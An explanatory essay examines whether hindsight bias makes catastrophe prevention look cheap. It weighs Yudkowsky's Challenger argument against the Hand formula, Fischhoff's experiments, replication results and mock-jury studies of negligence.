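# Hindsight bias and the cost of preventing catastrophes

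## What does it mean to say that hindsight makes prevention look cheap?

Hindsight bias, also called the "I-knew-it-all-along" effect, is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the first experimental tasks for measuring it. As Fischhoff recounts in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), researchers in other fields have since linked it to practical problems in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation, court judgments, the writing of history and safety engineering.

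The bias may also distort how people judge the cost of safety. After a disaster, the precaution that would have stopped it usually looks obvious and cheap, and whoever failed to take it looks careless. (A precaution here is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, including delaying or not going ahead.) Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, argued in the 2000s that this cheapness is an illusion, because nobody knew beforehand which warning mattered. Prevention would have meant acting on every warning that looked equally serious.

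Judging a decision ex ante means using only the information that existed before the event. Judging it ex post means taking the outcome into account. Judging ex post can be reasonable, because people learn from outcomes. An engineer who hears that a bridge has collapsed should trust similar bridges less. In a note on his early work in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff distinguishes hindsight bias from this "genuine learning". The engineer would be wrong only to suppose that the people in charge of the bridge could have known beforehand what the collapse revealed.

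### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky (2007) wrote in *Hindsight bias*, a short post now on the discussion site LessWrong, that in hindsight "we vastly underestimate the cost of effective safety precautions". His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal, called an O-ring, stiffened in the cold. There had been warning signs about the O-rings, but he argued that to prevent the accident, NASA would have had to attend to every warning sign that seemed as severe as the O-ring problem, without knowing which one would prove fatal. He granted that this was possible, but only under a general policy much more expensive than fixing the O-rings.

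The other version is in section 5.3 of Yudkowsky's chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. There he writes of "the cost of preventing catastrophe" and uses the same example in nearly the same words, but without the sentence about an expensive general policy. The chapter's wording is older than the blog post's, since it already appears in his draft of August 2006. He therefore first spelled out the comparison of costs in the blog post, which is the better text to argue with.

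Both versions also conclude that people learn lessons that are too specific. After the attacks of September 11, for example, American regulators banned box-cutters from aeroplanes. The general lesson in the post is that effective caution costs a great deal, because it means attending to problems that don't look obvious yet. In the chapter, the lesson is that people should do what they can to prepare for the unanticipated, and neither version argues against precaution itself.

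The word "catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. In a 2022 act that is now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the United States Code, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The usual academic definition of existential risk also includes the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, even if some people survive. The loss of a shuttle and its crew fits neither category. Yudkowsky's chapter is about the largest risks, but his evidence about hindsight comes from smaller events that many people survived and could look back on.

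### The single fix and the general policy

Suppose a railway's inspectors report cracks in 400 bridges in one year and grade every crack "serious". Strengthening a bridge costs $100,000, and the railway strengthens none of them. One bridge collapses, causing $20 million in losses.

Reporters then find the inspection sheet for that bridge and write that the railway could have saved $20 million by spending $100,000. The $100,000 is the cost of the single fix, meaning the cost of removing the one fault that turned out to cause the disaster. But the railway had 400 such sheets on file, and nothing on this one set it apart. To be sure of strengthening the right bridge, the railway would have had to strengthen all 400, for $40 million. That is the cost of the general policy, meaning the cost of acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time. In this example, it is 400 times the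 cost of the single fix and twice the loss from the disaster.

The 400 cracked bridges are the reference class, the set of comparable cases used to estimate a probability. The base rate is the share of those cases in which harm follows, here one in 400. If the railway had repaired all 400 bridges, 399 of the repairs would have been responses to false alarms, which are warnings that someone acts on although no harm would have followed.

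Reporters don't write about the 399. Fischhoff made much the same complaint about welfare-cheat scandals in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, an essay that Yudkowsky quotes. He pointed out that any fallible system makes errors of both kinds, so for every cheat who collects money, it also turns away some number of honest claimants. How the two error rates trade off depends on how accurate the judgments are and how much money is available. Someone who looks at one bad case alone can't tell whether the system is too lax, about right, or so strict that it produces too few scandals of that type.

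The railway example favours Yudkowsky's argument, however, because it allows no response to a crack except a full repair. Suppose instead that a $1,000 scan of each bridge could identify the ten worst, including the doomed one. Scanning all 400 and repairing ten would cost $1.4 million, which is fourteen times the single fix but still a small fraction of the loss. Yudkowsky's "attending to" every warning sign could mean either the scan or the repair, and the cost of prevention depends heavily on which he means.

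### The argument in steps

Neither text sets the reasoning out formally. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. People who know that a disaster happened overestimate how predictable it was from the information available beforehand. (Psychological)
2. As a result, the warning that preceded the disaster seems to them to have stood out from the other warnings of its time. (Psychological)
3. In fact, many other warnings looked just as serious. (Economic)
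4. Without foreknowledge, the only reliable way to prevent the disaster was to act on all of them, and that would have cost far more than acting on one. (Economic)
5. Therefore people looking back, who count only the one, greatly underestimate what prevention would have cost.

The psychological half starts with a well-supported claim, since Fischhoff's experiments measured the overestimate of predictability. The further claim that a warning "stood out" is less well supported. In the experiment that Yudkowsky describes, students read about a conflict of 1814 and gave probabilities for four possible endings. Only one ending could happen, so a student who raised the probability of one had to lower the others. Warnings don't compete in that way, because a person can believe that the fatal crack and the other 399 were all alarming.

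The idea that the others drop out of sight has some support, though more from reflection on how people write history than from experiments. In his essay, Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who thought historians make the existing order look inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won and playing down those that lost. Yudkowsky quoted the same passage when a reader challenged him. The idea that real signals are buried in noise is older than either man's work on the subject. It appears in Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which Fischhoff credits as a strong influence on his dissertation.

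No psychology experiment can establish the economic half of the claim. To find out whether many other warnings looked equally serious, one would have to check the files of a particular railway or space agency in a particular year. Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised this issue about September 11. He had supposed that the intelligence agencies probably also had minor warnings of mafia activity, of nuclear material for sale and of an invasion from Mars. A commenter who signed as Andrew doubted that the Martian warnings were credible. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have a "bias-correction bias", a habit of assuming that because a bias could explain a criticism, it does. Another commenter, David Balan, wrote that the officials responsible for preventing terrorism appeared to have worried about something much like what happened, and that their superiors ignored them.

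Yudkowsky replied to Balan by asking which other fifty things those officials were worried about. That is the right question, but the argument needs an answer to it. If the list really had fifty items of similar weight, the complaint against the superiors is much weaker. If it had two, acting on both would have taken few resources, and the critics were right.

Neither text cites any measurement of what people think prevention would have cost, so no number supports the word "vastly". Yudkowsky's main legal evidence, an experiment about a flood and a city drawbridge, measured how likely people thought the flood was and whether they called the city negligent.

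### The Hand formula

A precaution can be expensive and still be worth buying. American law has a well-known test for this, the Hand formula, under which a person owes a precaution when its cost is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm. The name is that of the judge who wrote it down, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*. In symbols, with B for the burden of the precaution, P for the probability and L for the loss, the precaution is due when

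B < P × L

The case was about the Anna C, a barge loaded with flour and moored at a crowded New York pier in January 1944. After men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines, the lines gave way. She drifted with five other barges into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her near the bottom. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame because the bargee was away.

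For the railway, P is one in 400 and L is $20 million, so P × L is $50,000. A repair costs $100,000, so the railway did not owe one on that bridge or any other. Now take a juror who knows about the collapse and feels that the crack had, say, a one in ten chance of bringing the bridge down. Hindsight has changed only P, but for that juror P × L is $2 million, twenty times the cost of the repair, and the railway looks grossly negligent.

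The number of warnings cancels out of the test because it multiplies both the cost of prevention and the expected loss. Having many similar warnings matters here because it lowers P, the chance that any given one is real, but a large enough loss can make up for that. If the collapse had cost $100 million, P × L would be $250,000 per bridge, and the railway should have repaired all 400, even though that would still cost 400 times as much as the single repair.

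Yudkowsky's post says that following up all such warnings is "much more expensive" than the single fix, which is true of the railway whether the loss is $20 million or $100 million. In a reply to Andrew, he went further and called that policy "prohibitively expensive", which is true of the railway only if the loss is $20 million. He didn't give the figures for probability and loss needed to support the stronger claim.

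Hand weighed the burden of a general policy of keeping a man aboard, rather than the tiny cost of having one there on the afternoon the barge broke loose. He accepted that the man must sometimes go ashore, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison," and he left open whether anyone need be aboard at night. But he held that the owner should have had a bargee there during the working hours of daylight, unless there was some excuse. He based this on things anyone could have known beforehand, such as the short January days and the constant wartime shifting of barges in and out. This bargee had been gone for twenty-one hours when the barges broke loose and had no honest excuse, so even on this ex ante judgment the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

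### Three mistakes that are easy to confuse

A critic of the railway might believe that the crack had a one in ten chance of causing a collapse, when the evidence at the time supported one in 400. This is hindsight bias in the strict sense, a mistake about probability that doesn't change any of the costs.

The critic might instead believe that strengthening a bridge costs $30,000 when it costs $100,000. This is a mistake about price, which checking invoices would correct, and it doesn't require hindsight. People make it before disasters too, often because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time and money their own plans will take.

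Or the critic might be right about both the probability of a collapse and the price of a repair, but still suppose that one repair would have been enough, when preventing the collapse without foreknowledge required 400. Yudkowsky's claim is about this mistake in counting the precautions needed. He doesn't suggest that people misjudge what it would have cost to fix an O-ring. A LessWrong wiki summary, reproduced in a later repost titled *SEQ RERUN: Hindsight Bias*, attributes the mistake to people forgetting that many other equally severe outcomes seemed as probable at the time. Overestimating the collapse's probability matters to the argument only because it supposedly causes people to undercount the precautions.

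Each of these needs its own evidence. An experiment in which jurors overrate the chance of a flood supports the supposed cause, but it doesn't test whether people miscount the precautions. A record of safety projects that ran over budget is evidence only about price. Errors in the number of precautions and the price of each can also offset one another, because the total bill is the product of the two. Someone who imagines that the railway needed 200 bridge repairs at $300,000 each will estimate $60 million. If it actually needed 400 repairs at less than $150,000 each, that estimate is too high even though it includes only half the bridges.

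Someone can also get the probability, the price and the number right and still condemn the railway because the bridge fell down. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when it was equally sound given the information available. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, in a first experiment with 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. Some participants then read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed, and all of them rated the decision to operate from −3 to 3. When the physician had made the decision, the average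 rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made it, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

Participants had to answer a question about the 8% risk correctly before giving a rating, so they can't simply have missed it. The gap also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count in judging a decision. Someone's harsh verdict after a disaster is therefore weak evidence that they have misjudged what prevention would have cost.

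## How well established is hindsight bias?

The psychological half of Yudkowsky's argument depends on an effect that Fischhoff first reported in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in November 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some facts in it favoured the British and others favoured the Gurkhas, who had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids. Fischhoff listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

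He randomly assigned 100 English-speaking students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to five groups of 20. The control group read only the passage. For each of the other groups, he added a final sentence that presented a different one of the four endings as true. The British won, so three of the groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.

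| Ending | Average probability from the control group | Average probability from the group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and three more stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two about patients in psychotherapy. That gave him 24 comparisons like the four in the table. In all 24, the group that had read an ending rated it as more probable than the control group did. The differences averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The largest was for the British victory, which is also the result people retell most often. Fischhoff called the tendency "creeping determinism", but only 2.1% of the people who had read an ending gave it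 a probability of 100%.

The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking class, those who read that the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, compared with 4.28 in the control group. They rated the small size of the Gurkha force as less important than the control group did, at 4.44 compared with 6.00. Of the experiments' results, these ratings come closest to the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the fatal warning seems afterwards to have stood out from the rest. But the pattern wasn't consistent, since students rated the Gurkhas' bravery as less important than the control group did whichever side they were told had won. The facts also all concerned one war, whereas the railway's inspectors had warnings about 400 different bridges.

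### Learning from the outcome, or failing to set it aside

Learning can also raise the probability people give an event after it has happened. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the next draw looks like 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should go up, to four in seven (57%) for someone who began with no idea of the mixture. A student who reads that the British won may likewise infer that such armies were stronger than the passage suggested. Some of the 10.8 points could therefore come from learning.

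Two further experiments in the 1975 paper weaken that defence. Fischhoff gave 80 students the same stories with endings attached and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the supposed ending still averaged 9.2 points above those of people who really had not known it. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the ending. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had not. Neither figure was reliably smaller than the original 10.8.

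Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how knowing the outcome affects their judgment. In discussing the experiment with the 80 students, he allowed that the students might have been aware of the effect but unable to undo it, and his data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

When Fischhoff asked students to ignore the ending they had been told, the effect was weak for the Gurkha story. Students told of a stalemate with a peace settlement rated that outcome 8.8 percentage points more likely than the control group did, but the gap was only 0.4 points for a British victory, and the other two endings were rated slightly less likely than in the control group. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error. Yudkowsky wrote that the students were asked "what they would have predicted", which is close to the question in this experiment, and that every group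 told an outcome gave it a "substantially higher" probability. For the Gurkha story, that second claim is true only in the experiment where students were not asked to ignore the ending.

His post also credits the study to the wrong paper, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), as does his 2008 chapter. One of his readers found the mistake by searching that paper for the word "Gurkha", which does not appear in it. The paper reports a different study. On the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had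 not. Quite a few events that they had called very unlikely did take place, but they remembered hardly any of these as events they had thought unlikely.

### Three components and several mechanisms

People who misremember their own forecast make a different error from people who overestimate how likely a war's ending was. Hindsight bias had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, when a review by Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs divided it into three components. Memory distortion is the belief that "I said it would happen", which researchers can measure only if they recorded what the person originally said. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, and foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, that it would.

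The distinction matters for judging the railway, because a critic who thinks that the crack doomed the bridge but that nobody could have known this has no reason to blame the people in charge. Yudkowsky's argument depends on foreseeability. Memory distortion is barely relevant to it, since most people who criticise NASA or the intelligence agencies never made a forecast that they could misremember. Roese and Vohs think that a stronger sense of foreseeability tends to bring a stronger sense of inevitability, but not the other way round, though they say the evidence for this ordering is still sparse.

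Fischhoff favoured the explanation that people immediately absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so they can't easily take it out again. He also considered two other explanations for hindsight bias. People may reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the points where events could have gone another way, or they may start with a probability of 100% for what happened and adjust it downwards too little.

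Later research on absorption has found that new information strengthens whatever in memory agrees with it. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Linda Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter, which in one version ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered details in ways that fitted the rape. A study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), which *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* follows up, suggests that the bias may partly be a by-product of useful learning. Even when people had learned only the values for other objects of the same kind, they remembered their own estimates as closer to the true values than they had been. Their estimates for new objects also improved.

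People also look for a causal story, and Roese and Vohs report that the bias grows when the story is simple. A surprising outcome can strengthen it too, but only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. They may then mistake the ease of understanding the event for evidence that it was always likely. The desires to see the world as orderly and to avoid blame also contribute. If simple stories do strengthen the bias, accidents with a single clear technical cause, such as the O-ring that stiffened in the cold, should produce more of it than those with muddled causes.

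One mechanism in the review comes close to the miscounting Yudkowsky had in mind. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people looking ahead understand that many causes can combine to produce many outcomes, but when they look back, they fix on the one outcome that occurred, attribute it to one or a few causes, and neglect chance. Dawes was writing about the causes of a single event, though, and someone could fully explain why one bridge fell without asking how many other bridges had cracks.

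### The size of the effect

Two teams have published meta-analyses of hindsight bias, which average the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher probability, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. Squaring .17 gives about .03, so knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

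Guilbault and colleagues (2004) averaged 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found d = .39, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation in a study is 20 percentage points, a d of .39 is a shift of about 8 points. The other meta-analysis's r of .17 converts to a d of about .35, so the two results are close. By the usual conventions in psychology, both effects are fairly small.

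Averages of published work can mislead because journals prefer positive results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reviews replication projects in social psychology and notes that only 30–50% of replication attempts have succeeded, with effects about half as large as the originals. Fischhoff's groups of 20 or fewer were small enough to warrant caution.

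His result has held up in the larger of the two recent attempts to repeat it. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants. They found an average d of .60, which is larger than either meta-analysis would suggest. With another 608 people, they repeated an experiment on judgments about the future from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff. In that experiment, people who learn the result of the first trial of a scientific study tend to be too sure that further trials will come out the same way. The average d was .40. Gilad Feldman, who worked on the 2021 paper, also worked on the 28 replications of classic studies that Chandrashekar and colleagues describe. Only 16 of those succeeded, so he and his collaborators in Hong Kong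 evidently don't confirm every classic result they test.

Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil, following a preregistered plan (one fixed in advance). They found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the ending. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they found a d of .12. They concluded that the original has "low replicability".

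FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failed ones. The true count is probably closer to one of each, because the two failures may be the same project. The second failure, a 2024 work by Pinto, covers the same extension to depressive symptoms as the work by Seda's team, and their main results are worded almost identically.

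We can compare these results by the share of people who know an outcome and rate it as more probable than the average person who doesn't know it does. With no bias, the share would be about half. Fischhoff reported the share for his main experiment. The other percentages below follow from the effect sizes if individual answers have a bell-shaped distribution.

| Source | Average effect (d) | Share above the uninformed average |
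|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff, main experiment of 1975 | not reported | just over 70% |
| Christensen-Szalanski and Willham | about .35 (from r = .17) | 63% |
| Guilbault and colleagues | .39 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues, judgments about the past | .60 | 73% |
| Chen and colleagues, judgments about the future | .40 | 66% |
| Seda and colleagues | .12 | 55% |

### Why the replications disagree

The two teams were repeating the same experiment, and the smaller Brazilian sample is probably not enough to explain the gap between .60 and .12. In Fischhoff's version, every participant read all four stories. If the Brazilian study did the same, and divided its 431 participants equally among a control group and four groups with different endings, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would detect an effect of .60 about 97% of the time and an effect of .39 about 70% of the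 time. If each person read fewer stories, the groups were smaller and the study could more easily have missed effects of either size.

Part of the disagreement may come from the label "failed". Seda's team report a pooled effect of .12, with a 95% confidence interval of .07 to .37. The interval excludes zero, which suggests a small bias rather than none. But an estimate normally lies near the middle of its interval, which here is .22. One of the three numbers may be a misprint, or the team may have used an unusual method. Until the discrepancy is explained, the .12 deserves little weight as a measurement, although the lack of significant differences in the main tests still counts against a large effect.

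The participants and the wording differed too. Brazilian readers may find a British colonial war, an American near-riot and two American therapy patients harder to picture. If sense-making drives the bias, a story that makes little sense to readers should produce less of it. However, Fischhoff's participants were students in Israel, many of whom read the stories in Hebrew, and Roese and Vohs report the bias in people around the world. Culture is therefore a possible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. The larger study should count for more because its result fits better with the meta-analyses, but the size of the effect probably varies a good deal with the people and the material.

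Blank and colleagues (2026) raise a different doubt, about how widely hindsight bias applies. In a study Rubin describes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. Preregistration is supposed to protect researchers from hindsight bias, yet scientists who had preregistered their studies rated their results about as expected as the others did (r = −.01). Blank's team concluded that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated". The scientists may still have been biased, since preregistration might fail to prevent it. Blank, who has studied hindsight bias for two decades, does not dispute that it exists.

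### Can it support "vastly"?

Yudkowsky used "vastly" about predictability as well as about cost. His post opens by saying that people who know an answer "vastly overestimate its predictability". That is wrong as a description of the average result. The average shift of 8 to 11 percentage points is real and worth correcting, but about a third of the people who know the outcome still rate it as no more probable than the average uninformed person does.

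Percentage points can make the effect look too small when the event is rare, so odds are a fairer measure. Fischhoff calculated that reading an outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. In the railway example, the odds that a given crack would bring down its bridge were 1 to 399. Doubling them makes the probability about one in 200 and raises the expected loss from $50,000 to just under $100,000, still less than the $100,000 repair. At the top of Fischhoff's range, the expected loss would be about $174,000 and the railway would look negligent. The imaginary juror who puts the chance at one in ten has multiplied the odds by 44, far more than any result in Fischhoff's paper.

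The multiplier may grow for very rare events. Fischhoff found that the less likely an outcome seemed to the control group, the more its odds rose for people who had read that it happened. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because a control group that happens to answer low makes the outcome look rarer and its rise look larger. The rarest outcome in his data also had a control-group probability of 6.3%, which is 25 times the railway's one in 400, so these experiments don't show how hindsight affects a probability as low as the railway's.

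The claim about cost doesn't depend on any of these numbers. If "vastly" is right in that claim, the reason is the number of similar warnings, which none of these experiments measured.

Disasters might still produce more hindsight bias than obscure wars do. Fischhoff mentioned earlier work on how people assign blame for accidents, in which they search the facts for a pattern that makes the accident look predictable and avoidable. That would make hindsight bias stronger for severe outcomes, but he thought such evidence was hard to separate from people's motives and emotions. *Hindsight bias in depression* suggests that the effect of a bad outcome depends on the person. In its two experiments with everyday scenarios, participants with more depressive symptoms judged bad outcomes, but not good ones, to be more foreseeable and inevitable.

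Real cases are suggestive but hard to interpret. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (2016), a review of the field, describes how an Italian court in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. The reviewers think the judges probably showed hindsight bias. They may well be right, but we can't tell from one verdict whether the judges overestimated how likely the earthquake had been or were angry about the deaths, or whether they would have been more lenient if it had killed three people.

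## Does knowing about an accident make people demand precautions they would not have bought?

A court hears a case only after someone has suffered harm, so nobody learns how the same judges would have ruled if no harm had occurred. Experimenters can describe the same decision to two groups and tell only one of them that a disaster followed. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) did this with a flood. Yudkowsky cites the result, which is closer to his claim than Fischhoff's accounts of war are, because participants judged whether a city should have paid for a precaution.

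### The drawbridge

Kamin and Rachlinski modelled their story on a well-known American court case of 1964. In their story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. An operator is on duty day and night during the shipping season. Keeping one there in winter too would cost $100,000 a year, but the operator could raise the bridge whenever ice, debris or a loose boat threatened to jam under it and dam the river. A flood would cause about $1,000,000 in damage.

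Each of 76 Stanford undergraduates heard a half-hour tape performed by actors and accompanied by slides. Of these, 25 listened to a hearing of the city's planning committee, which had not yet decided whether to have an operator. The other 51 listened to a trial held after the city had decided against an operator and a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter. The owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

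The same six witnesses spoke in both versions. One said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A civil engineer explained how ice or debris could dam the river, and a city official attacked the engineer as overzealous. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector claimed four or five cases in 40 years but couldn't recall a specific one.

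The closing instructions told participants to decide using the Hand formula. Given the two sums of money, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Participants at the trial had to judge that chance from what the city could have known when it made its decision. For 25 of them, the judge added a warning that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have gone differently or not happened.

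| What participants heard | Share in favour of the precaution |
|---|---|
| Hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) would hire the operator |
| Trial, after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) held the city liable |
| Trial, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) held the city liable |

Most people at the trials therefore condemned a choice that three-quarters of people at the hearing would have made. The gap between the hearing and the two trials combined is 33 percentage points. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 54 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

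The groups were also too small to show that warnings are useless. The judge's warning could have lowered the share holding the city liable by as much as 25 points without the study detecting it. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters 1999) describes a later experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington in which a warning did help. Knowing the outcome raised the share of mock jurors who found negligence from 29% to 57%. The share was only 37% when the defence lawyer told jurors who knew the outcome that the other side wanted them to be a "Monday-morning quarterback" and asked them not to second-guess the defendants.

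### A small shift in probability

The students' estimates of the flood's probability differed much less between the hearing and the trials than their verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski give separate averages for the people who favoured the precaution and those who didn't. Combining them gives about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trials. The odds were therefore about 1.5 times as high at the trials, which is near the lower end of the range in Fischhoff's experiments.

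Such a small shift could change so many verdicts because the 10% threshold lay between the two averages. If the operator had cost $300,000 a year, the threshold would have been 30%, and probably few people in either group would have wanted one. At $10,000 a year, nearly everyone might have. The jump from 24% to 57% therefore depends as much on the price Kamin and Rachlinski chose as on the strength of hindsight bias.

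The estimates may not even have caused the verdicts. They clustered on either side of the 10% threshold, with 14 people answering 5% and 11 answering 15%. People who favoured the precaution gave an average estimate of 15.9% at the hearing and 17.8% at the trials, while the rest averaged 7.0% and 6.5%. Some participants may have first decided whether to blame the city and then chosen a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski thought it more likely that people had judged whether the chance was above or below 10% and then picked a figure near it, but they accepted that one arguably can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

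They also acknowledged that a hearing is meant to find a sensible policy, while a trial is about blame. They had left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have widened the gap. A study by Susan and Gary LaBine, which Peters describes, avoids the difference in format because all the participants read the same kind of case file, about a therapist with a potentially violent patient. People who read that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable than people who read that he had harmed nobody or who read no outcome. They were also more likely to say that the therapist had failed to take reasonable precautions.

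None of this shows which group was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people looking ahead may underestimate the chance of anything that hasn't happened yet, which they call a possible "foresight bias". Peters points out that researchers had not tested whether judgments made before or after the event were closer to the true probability. The river was invented, so it has no true probability of flooding, but the testimony allows a rough check. If every year of dangerously high water had brought a jam and a flood, the yearly chance would have been 5 in 60, or about 8%. This isn't conclusive, because a jam in an ordinary year could push the figure higher, but it favours the students at the hearing.

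### The price never changed

Every participant in the drawbridge experiment was told that the precaution cost $100,000, so none had reason to underestimate it. An accounting officer gave the figure in her testimony, and the judge or chairman repeated it in instructions that participants also received in writing.

That sum was also the cost of a general policy, paying for an operator through the whole winter whether or not there was a flood, rather than for raising the bridge on the one night when the barge came down the river. In the version with the warning, the defence lawyer stressed this by asking participants to consider the waste of an operator "who would sit in a booth every hour of every day in the winter". Hand had likewise weighed the burden of keeping a man on the barge throughout the working day.

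So a participant who believed that the flood had been likely could blame the city without believing that prevention was cheap. Hindsight can make people demand a precaution that they would have refused beforehand, even if they know exactly what it costs. The experiment supports the psychological half of Yudkowsky's argument, but it could not have detected a mistake about cost.

To test for that mistake, experimenters would have to withhold the price from participants. They could give people the railway's 400 inspection sheets, tell only half of them which bridge fell, and ask everyone what it would have cost to make a collapse unlikely. If Yudkowsky is right, the people who know will give much lower figures because they will count fewer repairs. To check that reason, the experimenters would need to ask separately about the number of repairs and the price of each.

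### Judges and citizens

The gap between foresight and hindsight also appears in larger samples and among professionals, though its size varies. In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999) showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railroad with a stretch of track that had been declared hazardous. Some judged whether the railroad should comply with an order to stop running trains there. Others learned that an accident had since damaged the environment, and judged whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish and deter.

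*Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* (Hastie and Viscusi, 2002) compares the citizens with experienced trial judges who considered the same case. Before any accident, 33% of the citizens wanted the railroad to act, and after one, 67% favoured punitive damages. For the judges, the shares were 15% and 25%. The odds roughly quadrupled for the citizens and doubled for the judges, so the judges' lower starting point doesn't explain their smaller shift.

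The two percentages in each pair come from different questions. Punitive damages require recklessness, so someone could think that the railroad should have acted and still refuse to award them. If the accident had made no difference, we would expect the share who awarded damages to be lower than the share who thought the railroad should act, but in both groups it was higher. People may also have wanted to punish the railroad for the damage without thinking any differently about the risk.

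Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology, objected that the study tested individuals, whereas real jurors deliberate. Hastie and Viscusi agreed this was a reason for caution, but replied that group discussion had seldom removed strong, shared biases in other research. Lempert himself thought jurors probably do show hindsight bias.

Hastie and Viscusi mention that judges who were willing to award punitive damages also said the benefits of safety improvements exceeded their costs by a particularly wide margin. This is only indirect evidence about how judges estimate cost, because it compares judges who wanted to punish the railroad with judges who didn't, rather than judgments made before and after the accident. The margin could also look wide to a judge who thought the accident likely but estimated the cost of the improvements correctly.

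Hastie, Schkade and Payne told some citizens that the accident had caused $240,000 in damage and others that it had caused $24 million, but the amount had no effect on their verdicts or on any other measure. By contrast, Peters describes a study in which anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases that had gone wrong. Their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they believed that the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. He reports that most studies find that people assign more fault for severe injuries. It is therefore unclear whether larger disasters distort judgment more.

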